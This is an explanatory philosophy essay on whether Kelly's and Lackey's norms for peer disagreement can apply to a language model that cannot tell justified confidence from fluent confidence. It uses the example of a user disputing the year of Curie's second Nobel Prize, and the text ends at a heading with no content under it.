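# Whether justificationist norms of disagreement require access that a language model lacks

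## The disagreement norms and the argument from missing access

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of what a person should believe after learning that someone else disagrees. Philosophers took it up as a group only in this century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), and their examples involve people, such as jurors, weather forecasters and friends splitting a bill. The same question arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whenever a user contradicts them.

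A user asks a language model in which year Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, and the model correctly answers 1911. The user replies that this is wrong, but gives no reason, source or other year. Yielding would replace a true answer with a false one, or with none, on the word of someone who may have been thinking of Curie's first prize, in 1903. But a model that always held firm would also defend the wrong dates it sometimes produces, which it can state as confidently as the right ones. It therefore needs a norm for when to yield and when to hold firm. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Jennifer Lackey have each proposed a norm under which a thinker with good enough grounds may stand by her view. Whether a language model can follow such a norm is in dispute, because it may be unable to tell good grounds from mere fluency.

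### Peers and evidence

Most of the literature concerns epistemic peers. An epistemic peer on a question is someone as likely as oneself to be right about it, as estimated before the dispute starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight things that affect a person's chance of being right, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias. Peers can differ on several of these as long as the differences cancel out. Lackey's standard is less demanding than some. Brian Besong explains in *Disagreeing with Confidence* that it requires only that the two would have regarded each other as roughly equal on the matter beforehand. Lackey complains that peers would "begin to sound very much like epistemic clones" if everything relevant had to be equal.

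The word "peer" is also used for two different estimates. The first is how likely each person is to be right, and the second is how likely each is to be right given that they disagree. Suppose Janice and Danny have often got different answers to the same maths problems, and that in those cases Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and neither 20%. Danny should think they are equally likely to be right the next time they differ, so they are peers on the second estimate. Now suppose I think Taylor is as well informed as I am about global warming, and so as likely to judge correctly whether it is happening. If I imagine Taylor denying it, I might still be 95% confident in my own view. Taylor is then my peer on the first estimate but my inferior on the second. In the Curie exchange the second estimate is the useful one, since the disagreement has already happened. It depends on how often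 users who flatly reject a date turn out to be right, which could differ from how often users know dates.

A user and a model fit the definition badly because each has evidence the other lacks. The model's training text covers far more about Nobel Prizes than almost any user has read. The user may have an encyclopedia open, and she will usually know more than the model about her own street or employer. They also have no history of past disputes to compare, and in an ordinary conversation the model has almost no information about who is typing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls disputes like this "unknown" cases, in which one has no basis for ranking the other party as peer, superior or inferior. It suggests treating them like peer disagreements, using an analogy with body weight. Two people rarely weigh exactly the same, but someone who has to act on their weights and cannot tell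 who is heavier will act as she would if they weighed the same. Michel Croce reaches the same conclusion in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*.

If that is right, the norms for peers cover the Curie exchange even though the two parties are not strictly peers. But this is open to doubt, because a model that has reason to think it is more accurate than most users on well-documented dates has some evidence about which party is more reliable. Its case then looks more like disagreement with an epistemic inferior, where philosophers generally allow the better-placed party to keep its view.

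First-order evidence bears directly on the disputed question; for Curie's prize it would include the Nobel records and the biographies. Higher-order evidence is evidence about whether one's evidence or reasoning on the question was good. Jonathan Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, gives the example of a reliable source who tells you that butter is healthier than margarine. You then learn that the source has money in the butter trade. This is evidence about the testimony you were relying on, not about butter. News that a peer disagrees is a standard example of higher-order evidence, because the peer was as likely as you to judge the matter well and reached a different conclusion, which is some reason to suspect that you made a mistake.

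The same thing can be both first-order and higher-order evidence. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, count something as higher-order evidence about a claim when it bears on the claim by indicating whether believing the claim is rational or supported by the evidence. They add that a peer's dissent can also be first-order evidence against the claim, and that philosophers who overlook this have found conciliation easier to resist than it is. Pushback, meaning a user's statement that the model's answer is wrong, is also evidence of both kinds. "That's wrong" is weak testimony that the year was not 1911 and a sign that the model may have made a mistake.

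A defeater is new information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. Matheson defines it as anything that, when added to evidence that justifies an attitude, leaves a combination that no longer justifies it. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, such as a Nobel certificate showing a different year from the one you believed. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the belief. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on a table that looks red, its appearance is no longer a good reason to think it is red, though you have learned nothing about its actual colour. Matheson compares the effect of peer disagreement to undercutting. Chen and Worsnip report that others object to this comparison because the lamp breaks a link that would otherwise have held, whereas higher-order evidence suggests that there was never a link.

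### Three norms for disagreement

Holding firm, or being steadfast, means keeping one's belief or confidence after learning of a disagreement. Conciliating means moving one's confidence towards the other person's view. The best-known conciliatory norm is the equal-weight view. Thomas Kelly, who rejects it, states it in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011) as the rule that one should give a peer's opinion and one's own equal weight.

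Its usual illustration comes from David Christensen. Five friends split a restaurant bill evenly with a 20 percent tip. One does the sum in his head and becomes highly confident that each share is $43. Another, with an equally good record at such sums, becomes highly confident that it is $45. Most people think the first friend should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. The rule is to average the peers' confidence in each claim. If one peer's confidence in a claim is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other's is 0.3, both should end at 0.5. The answers themselves are not averaged, so nobody has to conclude that the share is $44.

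The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the equal-weight view into three claims. Learning that a peer disagrees gives you a reason to think you are mistaken. That reason is as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are right. Your grounds for discounting the peer must be independent of the dispute. Under this third claim, called Independence, you may discount a friend's arithmetic because she has had too much wine, but not because you got $43 and she says $45.

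In the Curie exchange, this norm implies that a model with 0.9 confidence in 1911 should drop to 0.5 when a user of unknown standing has 0.1 confidence in that date, which leaves the model with no answer to give. Under Independence, it cannot dismiss the user's view on the ground that the prize really was in 1911.

Kelly and Lackey both reject Independence. On Kelly's total-evidence view, a thinker who disagrees with a peer may keep most of her confidence if she has judged the first-order evidence correctly and it is strong enough to outweigh the higher-order evidence of the peer's dissent. Jennifer Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, proposes instead that a thinker may hold firm when her confidence was already highly justified and she has personal information. Personal information is what she knows about her own condition but not about the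 other person's, such as that she is not exhausted or on medication.

To average opinions, as on the equal-weight view, a thinker needs only the opinions and some estimate of how likely each party is to be right. To apply Kelly's norm or Lackey's, she must also consider how good her own grounds were.

### Justification from the inside and the outside

Philosophers have long disputed what makes grounds good. Internalists about justification hold that a person whose belief is justified can, by reflection alone, become aware of what justifies it. Externalists deny that this is always so. The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism, according to which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can tell.

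Internalism has weaker and stronger forms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes with an example. You believe that Canada geese have landed in the park because someone who has just come from there told you so. On the weak form, your belief is justified only if you can bring to mind what justifies it, here the testimony. On the strong form, you must also be able to recognise the testimony as what justifies the belief. Neither form requires you to be thinking of the testimony now, which would be too demanding, since most of what people know is stored in memory. For example, someone who learned at school that Illinois was Abraham Lincoln's home state has probably long forgotten how she learned it.

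The argument about language models depends on access, the ability to tell by introspection or reflection whether one's belief is justified. This is closer to the strong form than to the weak one, but it requires slightly more. A thinker might recall the testimony about the geese, see that her belief rests on it, and still be unable to judge whether the testimony was any good.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument against the model runs:

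1. Kelly's and Lackey's norms permit holding firm only when one's justification is strong.
2. An agent can follow a norm only if it can tell whether the norm's condition holds.
3. A language model cannot tell justified confidence from confidence that is merely fluent.
4. So a language model cannot follow these norms, and it needs an externalist substitute.

The argument assumes that the model has confidence in its answers and, at least sometimes, justification for them. This assumption needs its own defence, but without it there would be no norm that the model could fail to meet.

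Internalists and externalists will draw different conclusions from this. Some internalists think that a belief is justified only if the believer can become aware of what justifies it. If the model has no such awareness, they will say that its answers are never justified. The condition in (1) then always fails, so Kelly's and Lackey's norms never permit the model to hold firm, whether or not (2) is true. An externalist can allow that the model's answer about Curie is very well justified. For him, the problem is that the model cannot tell this answer from a badly justified one, and that affects whether it can follow the norm only if (2) is true.

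Premise (1) is a reading of two philosophers, so anyone who denies it must say that they also permit holding firm on weaker grounds. The texts offer some support for this. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one with a confidence of 0.7 in a hypothesis and the other slightly lower, each of whom recognises that the other's figure is also reasonable. He thinks neither has to change their confidence. A denier could also use Christensen's distinction between a rational belief and a rational response to new information. Suppose the model had made up its date and the user's objection was worthless. Ignoring the objection might then be the right response to it, even though the answer was unsupported before the objection and still is.

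Premise (2) is a claim about norms for all agents, not just language models. Suppose a nurse is told to give a drug only to patients with no penicillin allergy, but she cannot find out whether a particular patient has one. If she gives the drug, she may happen to do what the instructions permit, but it is harder to say that she followed them. If following any norm requires being able to check its conditions, then every norm must be transparent, meaning that an agent can always tell whether those conditions hold. Someone who denies (2) accepts norms that are not transparent and says that an agent can follow a norm, or at least be bound by it, without being able to check. Kelly leans this way. He says that people who respond well to their evidence usually have some awareness of doing so, but that such facts are not "perfectly transparent", and he still lets the quality of the response help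 determine what they may believe.

Premise (3) is empirical. Denying it requires claiming that something in the model differs between answers it has good grounds for and answers that merely sound right, and that the model can use this difference when a user objects. A difference that only an engineer with instruments could detect would not refute the premise. The premise must also mean more than that good and bad answers can seem alike from the inside, because Kelly says that people who reason badly may feel exactly as certain as people who reason impeccably. A defender of (3) must therefore either argue that models are worse placed than people to tell good answers from bad, which takes evidence about both, or accept that the argument applies to people as well. If it does apply to people, hardly anyone can follow Kelly's norm or Lackey's, which might be a reason to reconsider (2).

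The conclusion makes two claims, and the premises support only the first. One could accept (1) to (3) and decide that a model should conciliate whenever a user objects, even though it would then give up 1911 along with the invented dates. The second claim also requires the premise that a model should sometimes hold firm. Anyone who adds that premise has to say what could justify holding firm if the model's own view of its grounds cannot. There are three main candidates: the reliability of the process that produced the answer, whether or not the model can detect it; the merits of the model's trained disposition to hold firm, assessed over many conversations; and evidence about the model's accuracy that its developers have and the model does not.

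## What justified confidence could be in a language model

Premise (3) assumes that justified confidence differs from merely fluent confidence. This difference is separate from the one between true and false answers. Someone who believes that the sky is blue because her horoscope said so is right, but she isn't justified because she has no good reason for the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* contrasts such cases with a physicist in the late 1700s who understood Newton's arguments and was justified in accepting Newton's physics, although Einstein later showed it to be wrong. A model can likewise give the correct date by luck, or have good reasons for a date that turns out to be wrong.

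### Having support and using it

John Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* describes two jurors who have followed a trial closely. The evidence gives both of them good reason to think the defendant guilty, and both believe that he is. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Philosophers say that the claim is propositionally justified for both jurors, since both have good reasons to believe it, but that only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified, because she believes it for those reasons. They call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation.

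Turri argues that basing a belief on good reasons is not enough to justify it. In one of his examples, a juror called Miss Improper reasons from the defendant's motive, his threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, but she takes these facts to show guilt only because of what she reads in tea leaves. In another, two men know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the two teams will play. Both conclude that the Spurs will win, one by ordinary logic and the other by a rule that lets him infer anything from any two premises. That rule would just as easily have let him conclude that the Spurs will lose.

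These cases suggest a definition for models. A model's confidence in an answer is justified if the model has support that makes the answer about as likely as the confidence implies, and if the confidence depends on that support in a sound way, such as through a valid inference or a correct reading of a text. Confidence is merely fluent if it depends on how well the answer fits word patterns that were common in training, and would be just as high without any support for that particular answer. Confidence can also be neither justified nor merely fluent, as when a model draws a bad inference from good evidence. This is Miss Improper's mistake, and it need not involve fluency.

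### Two answers with equal confidence

Suppose a user asks a model where Marie Curie was born, and then where Jan Nowak, an obscure chemist invented for this example, was born. The model answers "Warsaw" to both questions with a confidence of 0.9, and both answers are correct. Its training text gave Curie's birthplace thousands of times but mentioned Nowak only once, in a list of conference speakers that didn't include where he came from. The model gave the second answer because "Warsaw" very commonly follows a Polish name, the word "chemist" and the phrase "was born in".

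Changing the name would show the difference. If the user asks about Copernicus instead of Curie, the answer should change to Toruń. If she replaces Nowak with an invented Polish surname, the model will still answer Warsaw, with the same confidence. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar check by Biran and colleagues, who set aside any fact that a model could predict without using critical parts of the question, since it was then only guessing.

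The answer about Nowak does have some support. If a fifth of Polish chemists were born in Warsaw, a Polish chemist's name justifies a confidence of about 0.2 that he was born there, not 0.9. So a fluent answer can be a sensible guess that the model holds far too confidently. A model that could detect this would do better to lower its confidence than to drop the answer.

The two replies depend on different things, but both consist of the same word with the same confidence, so a reader can't tell from the replies alone which is which.

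### Evidence in the conversation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) says that a model's evidence comes from its training data and its prompts. When a user objects, the model can process the prompt again, but it cannot go back to the training data.

The easiest case is an answer that the model reads off a document. Suppose the user pastes in a biography of Curie and asks for the year of her second Nobel Prize. The biography gives the year, so the conversation contains support for the answer. Whether the model has that support as evidence also depends on what the model can do with it. Turri proposes that a claim is propositionally justified for someone because she has some way of coming to believe it that would make her belief justified. By that standard, a biography in a language that the model handles badly may give it no usable evidence.

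Even if the model can read the biography, its answer may not be based on the biography, since the model would probably have said 1911 anyway. Most accounts of basing require the reason to cause the belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, but not every cause counts. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man is so startled to see Sylvia that he spills tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause this belief but is not his reason for it. Kevin McCain tries to exclude such cases by counting only direct causes. He also requires the reasons to be enough to sustain the belief if its other direct causes are removed.

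Experimenters can run something close to McCain's test on a model. They can change the year in the biography to 1912 and see whether the answer changes too. Or they can ask about an invented fact that appears only in the document, so the model could not have learned it in training. Neither check shows that the model used the document properly. If the biography mentions the 1903 prize first and the 1911 prize last, a model that copies the last year in the text will get the answer right. Experimenters could detect this by reversing the order of the sentences, because the model would then answer 1903.

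*Epistemic basing relation* (Patrick Bondy, 2017) lists other accounts. On one, a belief rests on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. Another depends on what the believer would say in defence of the belief. The two could easily give different results for a model. It might cite the biography when asked for its source, yet still answer 1911 after the user explains that the biography is a forgery. The dispositional account is more useful here, because the point of asking about a model's grounds is to find out whether it would change its answer if those grounds failed.

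An answer derived step by step raises a similar difficulty. If the user asks how many years separated Curie's two Nobel Prizes, the model may write that she won the first in 1903 and the second in 1911, then subtract to get eight. Anyone can check this reasoning in the conversation, but the model might have answered "eight" whatever steps it wrote first.

Philosophers disagree about a similar human case. Keith Lehrer imagines a superstitious lawyer who believes, because of a card reading, that his client did not commit the last of eight murders. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves this, and he sees that it is correct. But the argument alone could not convince him, because he badly wants to believe that one person committed all eight murders. He keeps his belief only because he trusts the cards. Lehrer thinks the argument can still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman replies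 that the belief is not justified if it depends on the cards alone. Goldman's view is the better guide for a model facing an objection, because refuting the model's written steps will not change its answer if those steps had no influence on it.

Fierro and colleagues use a weaker test. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals and had it explain its answer step by step. They checked that the steps were correct and concluded that the model knew the claim, in the sense of having a justified true belief. Correct steps show that good support was available to the model, but showing that the answer depended on them would also require altering a step and seeing whether the answer changed. A derivation also usually needs premises from outside it. In the Curie example, the model recalled 1903 and 1911 from training, so its conclusion is only as well supported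 as those dates.

### Recalled answers and forgotten evidence

When a model answers from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, it usually has no source to go back to. People are often in a similar position. For example, a woman may remember Lincoln's home state but not how she learned it. Many such beliefs seem obviously justified.

Goldman turned this into an argument against internalism. In his example, Sally learned from a science article in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for people. She still believes this, but she has forgotten the article and has no other evidence. In a second version, she got the same belief from an unreliable source, which she has also forgotten. The two Sallys can now bring the same things to mind. If justification depends only on present mental states, their beliefs must be equally justified, but Goldman thinks the first belief is justified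 and the second is not.

The standard way of agreeing with him is preservationism. Matthew Frise's *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (2016) defines this as the view that a belief that was justified when formed and is retained in memory is prima facie justified via memory, meaning justified unless something defeats it. On this view, the *Times* article still supports Sally's belief, although she has forgotten the article. Frise calls preservationism an unchallenged orthodoxy but argues that it is either false or lacks key support.

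Internalists can instead appeal to something Sally has now. She might reason that she feels sure about broccoli and that such feelings have usually been right. This reasoning would justify her second belief just as well as her first, so an internalist who accepts it has to reject Goldman's verdict on the unreliable source.

Like the two Sallys, two models, one trained on sound sources about Curie and the other on unreliable ones, might give the same date with the same confidence and have nothing to cite for it. But preservationism requires an earlier belief that was justified when it was formed, and a model may never have had one. Sally read an article in a newspaper she had reason to trust. In pre-training, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, a model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure then adjusts its parameters slightly to make the actual next word more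 probable. The basic procedure is the same for a sentence from the *Times* as for one from a tabloid.

Thousands of pages giving 1911 will affect the weights more than one page giving 1912, so a defender of the comparison could say that the weights still reflect how much support a claim had. Thousands of copies of the same mistake, however, would also have more effect than one careful correction. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing better training text, but then the developers, not the model, have judged the sources.

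The internalist reply is also harder to make for a model. Sally has learned over many years when she can trust her memory. A standard model starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so it cannot build up such experience by itself. It could learn from its training text or its instructions that models like it are usually right about famous scientists. This would give it some reason to trust its answer about Curie, and some reason to be less sure about Nowak if it could tell that he was obscure. That knowledge would not help with two equally famous people when the model had learned about only one of them.

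Generating an answer afresh does not by itself set a model apart from a person. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, psychologists abandoned philosophers' old picture of memory as a storehouse, from which people take out what they once put in, during the twentieth century. They now think that people partly rebuild a memory when they recall it, using background information and whatever is around them at the time. The trouble with the answer about Nowak is that training left the model nothing about his birthplace to rebuild from.

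Sinan Dogramaci's *Forget and Forgive* (2015) offers a further argument for trusting memory, using the case of Joe, who has forgotten his evidence about the health benefits of coffee. If Joe's belief is irrational, he has no rational option, because he has no reason to revise it either. The same argument would favour letting a model keep a recalled answer while nobody disputes it. But once a user objects, the model has at least some reason to revise, so the argument no longer settles what it should do.

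If a recalled answer is justified, its justification must therefore come largely from its connection to training on dependable text about the fact in question. Externalists can accept this, and reliabilists would add that the process must usually produce true answers. Recalled answers are also the strongest case for premise (3), because the model can no longer examine the text that would distinguish a good answer from a fluent one.

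### Whether models have beliefs

The discussion so far has assumed that a model has beliefs and degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences. The usual ways of finding out what people believe do not work well for a model. A person who chooses to get a dollar if it rains rather than a dollar if it snows shows that she thinks rain is more likely, but a model cannot receive the dollar. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the model. Researchers train a probe, a separate and usually small program, to decode whether the model represents a sentence as true from its activations (its internal numerical state) as it processes the sentence.

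They set out four criteria that such a representation should meet, each of them a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: it should mostly be right about claims on which the model can be expected to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should be consistent across rephrasings and logical combinations. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
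- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output.

A probe's accuracy alone can mislead. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently picked up something that coincided with truth only in the original data. There is also weak evidence against uniformity. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction representing truth in a model's activations seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. To test whether a model uses the supposed truth representation, researchers alter it and see whether the model's performance gets worse. For example, if the representation of "umbrellas help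 keep people dry" is pushed towards falsity, the model might recommend taking a newspaper out in the rain.

A representation could meet all four criteria without being justified. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but they chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models succeed. That choice makes sense for finding out what a model believes, but it doesn't settle premise (3), because the model might represent both of its Warsaw answers as true in exactly the same way.

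Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are more doubtful, particularly about degrees of confidence. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. A probe that predicts truth better than chance shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model has a belief, let alone a degree of belief.

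Keeling and Street also argue that the usual measurements might miss a model's credences even if it has them. One method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. But the counts depend on temperature, a setting that makes the output probabilities more even or more extreme, and a user can change it without changing what the model has learned. They suggest that using the training temperature and sampling from the full range of outputs would remove this distortion, but they still see no established reason why the resulting counts should reveal credences.

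Another method uses the output probabilities directly. Ask whether Curie won her second prize in 1911, add up the probabilities of "yes" and its synonyms, do the same for "no", and calculate:

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

With 0.70 on "yes" words and 0.10 on "no" words, the formula gives 0.875. If another 0.12 was on "probably", the formula ignores it, although "probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine that probability with the 0.70 for "yes". Rewording the question can also change the figures. This is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to attribute a credence to the model, because it is also a failure of the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein ask for. Random variation between answers is a weaker objection, since people's reports of their own confidence vary too.

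Whether a model knows something also depends on how knowledge is defined. Fierro and colleagues found that Llama-3 generated statements that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The model did not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a true belief consistent with everything else one believes, but it did if knowledge requires only that the belief usually leads to correct predictions about related matters.

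Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not currently know anything and 11% said that they do. Of the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Philosophers agreed most often, at 62%, with the definition that knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue, which means reaching the truth because one was aiming at it. The survey records opinions, so it cannot settle whether models know things. But they suggest that one way to apply the virtue definition would be to separate the mechanisms by which a model recalls a fact from those by which it guesses, which is how the answers about Curie and Nowak differ.

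### What remains without beliefs

If models have no beliefs, Kelly's and Lackey's norms do not apply to them as written, since these norms are about what a thinker should believe. Models would also lack doxastic justification, because they would have no beliefs to justify. But the biography would still support the answer 1911, and experimenters could still find out whether the model's answer depends on the biography. The two Warsaw answers would also still differ in what produced them.

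A reduced notion of confidence still applies to a language model. Keeling and Street acknowledge that someone who only wants to know how far to trust an answer needs a number that matches how often such answers are right, whether or not it reflects a mental state. One can then restate the norms as rules about when a model should repeat, qualify or withdraw an answer after an objection. Premise (3) becomes the claim that nothing in the model both differs between supported and merely fluent answers and can control which of these three things the model does.

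## Kelly's right-reasons and total-evidence views

Kelly has defended two views about when a thinker may hold firm against a peer. Philosophers usually call his 2005 view the right-reasons view. In 2010 he replaced it with the total-evidence view. On both views, what a thinker should believe after a disagreement depends partly on how well she judged the evidence beforehand. She may be unable to tell how well she judged it, so both views raise the question of whether she needs to be able to tell.

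Kelly defines epistemic peers as people who have the same evidence and arguments and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. This requires more similarity than just being equally likely to be right. A user and a model seldom have the same evidence, which limits what Kelly's views imply about disagreements between them.

### The 2005 view

Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argued that once a thinker has carefully examined the evidence, the mere fact that a peer disagrees does not make it irrational for her to keep her belief. He was answering an argument from symmetry, which holds that it seems arbitrary for either party to favour her own opinion when neither is cleverer or better informed. Kelly replied that this leaves out how well each judged the evidence on this occasion. One of two equally skilled chess players can lose a game without being the weaker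 player. Likewise, a thinker can conclude that her peer has misjudged this body of evidence and still regard him as a peer. If each accuses the other of misjudging it, the reasonable one is whoever holds the view that the evidence supports.

Kelly also argued that whether anyone disagrees is often an accident. His example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two, on which philosophers are divided. If a tyrant killed everyone who favoured one box, the survivors' agreement would be no evidence for taking two. Kelly then imagined a world with the same arguments as ours, where everyone who has studied the problem happens to find the case for one box more convincing. He thought that a student who knew all the arguments should reach the same view in both worlds. This second case is less persuasive because nobody forced the agreement, so it might well be evidence of something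 in the arguments that the student had missed.

Kelly already accepted that a peer's opinion is higher-order evidence. He was unsure whether it should also affect one's confidence in the disputed claim, because that might count the same evidence twice. A peer who lists her reasons for a claim will list her evidence, but not the fact that she believes the claim. Kelly compared her belief to a teenage driver's age. An insurer charges teenagers more because they are reckless on average, but if it knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove, his age would add nothing to its estimate of his risk. The comparison works only if the thinker has assessed the evidence correctly, as the insurer is supposed to have done with the driving record. If the thinker may have misjudged it, her peer's assessment is a useful check on her own.

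### Why Kelly changed his mind

In the later paper, Kelly describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. Her proof is sound, she understands it, and she is practically certain of the result. She shows it to one colleague after another, and each independently declares it unsound, until the whole profession agrees that she has proved nothing. Kelly thinks the mathematician would be unreasonable to remain practically certain, even though everyone else is wrong.

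Kelly therefore argues that she should have lost some confidence after the first colleague disagreed. Otherwise she could have stayed as certain as before, ignored the second colleague too, and done the same with everyone else in the profession. Giving a peer's dissent no weight means treating it as certain that the peer made the mistake, and she cannot be certain of that even when it is true. Kelly compares her to someone who reasons flawlessly while drunk but still has grounds for trusting the reasoning less.

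A thinker who has learned of a disagreement therefore has three pieces of evidence: the original evidence, the fact that she formed one opinion from it, and the fact that her peer formed another. Suppose the original evidence strongly favours a claim, she believes it, and her peer is equally confident that it is false. Kelly holds that she should end up less confident than the original evidence alone would support, but still above 0.5. In the Curie exchange, if the evidence supported 0.9 confidence in the answer 1911 and an equally well-placed user had 0.1, the right confidence would be between 0.5 and 0.9, though Kelly gives no formula for the exact value.

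Kelly's explanation of the drop in confidence is doubtful. He says that the two opinions balance each other, so that more of the total evidence now favours agnosticism. But evenly balanced evidence need not lower anyone's confidence. If one opinion multiplies odds of 9 to 1 by four and the other divides them by four, the odds are still 9 to 1. The mathematician's case suggests a better explanation, that the dissent gives her some reason to doubt that the original evidence was as strong as she thought.

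The weight of dissent varies from case to case. The shared opinion of many peers can outweigh almost any first-order evidence if they reached it independently. People who copied a view from the same teacher add little to the teacher's own opinion. By the same reasoning, a user who tells a model three times that it is wrong has given it only one opinion. But Kelly also considers a friend who works out that each share of a restaurant bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The first-order evidence here is so strong that one may more or less dismiss the friend's answer, however good his record.

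### The case against splitting the difference

Kelly (2010) argues mainly against the equal-weight view. He imagines two peers, here called Ana and Ben, who have the same substantial evidence about a hypothesis. Ana's confidence in the hypothesis is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.8. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 0.5, whatever the evidence is. Kelly also supposes that the evidence supports 0.2, so Ana assessed it correctly and Ben greatly overestimated how strongly it favours the hypothesis.

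Before they meet, only Ben has a reason to change his mind. Afterwards, the equal-weight view requires each of them to move by 0.3. Kelly agrees that Ben should come down and that Ana should probably go up a little, but he finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one of them made a mistake. The equal-weight view also implies that once they have compared opinions, the original evidence no longer affects what they should believe, even though they still have it.

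Kelly also raises a bootstrapping objection, which he credits to Aaron Bronfman. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one peer has reached 0.7 and the other 0.9, and they split the difference at 0.8. On the equal-weight view, 0.8 is now reasonable and anything lower would be unreasonable, even though both peers misread the evidence and the peer who started at 0.7 has moved further from 0.3. The view therefore implies that two peers with unreasonable beliefs can arrive at a reasonable one just by meeting and splitting the difference.

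Kelly extends the argument to a single thinker. If opinions alone determine what two, three or four peers should believe, it seems arbitrary to deny that they do so for one. A thinker who misread her evidence and arrived at a credence of 0.7 would then be reasonable to hold it simply because she had arrived at it.

A defender of the equal-weight view could reply that a reasonable opinion requires both splitting the difference and having judged the original evidence correctly. This would imply that after Ana and Ben split the difference, Ana's opinion is reasonable and Ben's is not. Kelly finds that hard to accept, because the two would then have the same evidence, including each other's opinions, and the same confidence of 0.5.

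*A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, by Cohen, reports and develops a similar reply from Christensen. Someone who splits the difference has responded correctly to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion, but her belief need not be rational overall. Cohen compares someone who believes, on the word of a Ouija board, that London is in France, and who then learns that Obama is in London. If she keeps her belief about London, it would be incoherent not to conclude that Obama is in France. Rationally, though, she should give up the belief about London rather than draw that conclusion. Likewise, the equal-weight view could prohibit only the combination of having a confidence of 0.8, facing a peer whose confidence is 0.2, and refusing to move. Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, is sympathetic to this reading of norms of disagreement.

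This answers the bootstrapping objection, but Cohen points out that it leaves the equal-weight view with no account of what someone who misjudged the evidence should believe. On Kelly's view, she should have whatever confidence her total evidence supports.

### When good and bad reasoning feel the same

Ben can also cite Kelly's norm. He thinks he judged the evidence correctly, and he may feel as certain as Ana does. If both hold firm because they think the evidence is on their side, the norm permits only Ana to do so, but neither has any further sign of which of them it permits.

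In the full version of the 2010 paper, Kelly compares this problem to a case of two thermometers that have been equally reliable in the past but now read 68 and 72 degrees. Even if mine is working perfectly and yours is not, it would be unreasonable for me to favour mine if I have no way of knowing this. His first reply is that peers who have shared their arguments are better placed than people reading thermometers, because they can examine how each view was reached. Ana has heard Ben's arguments and found them inadequate, so she has in effect seen his thermometer malfunction. But Kelly admits that this may not be enough, since someone who opens up two thermometers may still not know which mechanism is faulty.

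Kelly's main reply is that Ana will typically have more justification than Ben for thinking that she judged the evidence well, even if nothing about her past record favours her. People who reach the right conclusion usually do so because they recognise that the evidence supports it, and nobody can recognise something that she has no justification for believing. So Ana is justified in thinking that the evidence supports 0.2. Ben cannot have recognised that it supports 0.8, because it does not, so at most he mistakenly thought that it did.

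Kelly calls this "upward epistemic push", meaning that good evidence for a claim also helps to justify the belief that it is good evidence, at least for people competent to assess it. He argues that Ana would not need further evidence about her evidence, using an example from Nick Beckstead. You can recognise that all the evidence you now have supports the belief that the sun is larger than the moon. You cannot be relying on further evidence to recognise this, because all your evidence is already included.

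This reply relies on a limited kind of access. Ana must be able to tell, by thinking about the evidence, that it supports her view. She need not have a feeling of certainty that Ben lacks, and Ben need not be able to discover his mistake. Similarly, a person who is awake can usually tell that she is, although someone dreaming might be just as convinced of being awake. Kelly says that nothing alerts a person who misjudges the evidence, and that further reflection may never reveal the error.

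In a footnote, Kelly also mentions a reply that requires even less access. One could grant that Ana is no more justified than Ben in thinking that she judged the evidence better, but deny that this affects what she should believe about the hypothesis. A belief can be justified even if the believer has no justification for thinking that it is. Kelly does not develop this reply, and if he accepted it, he would not need most of his answer to the thermometer comparison.

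### Cohen's objections

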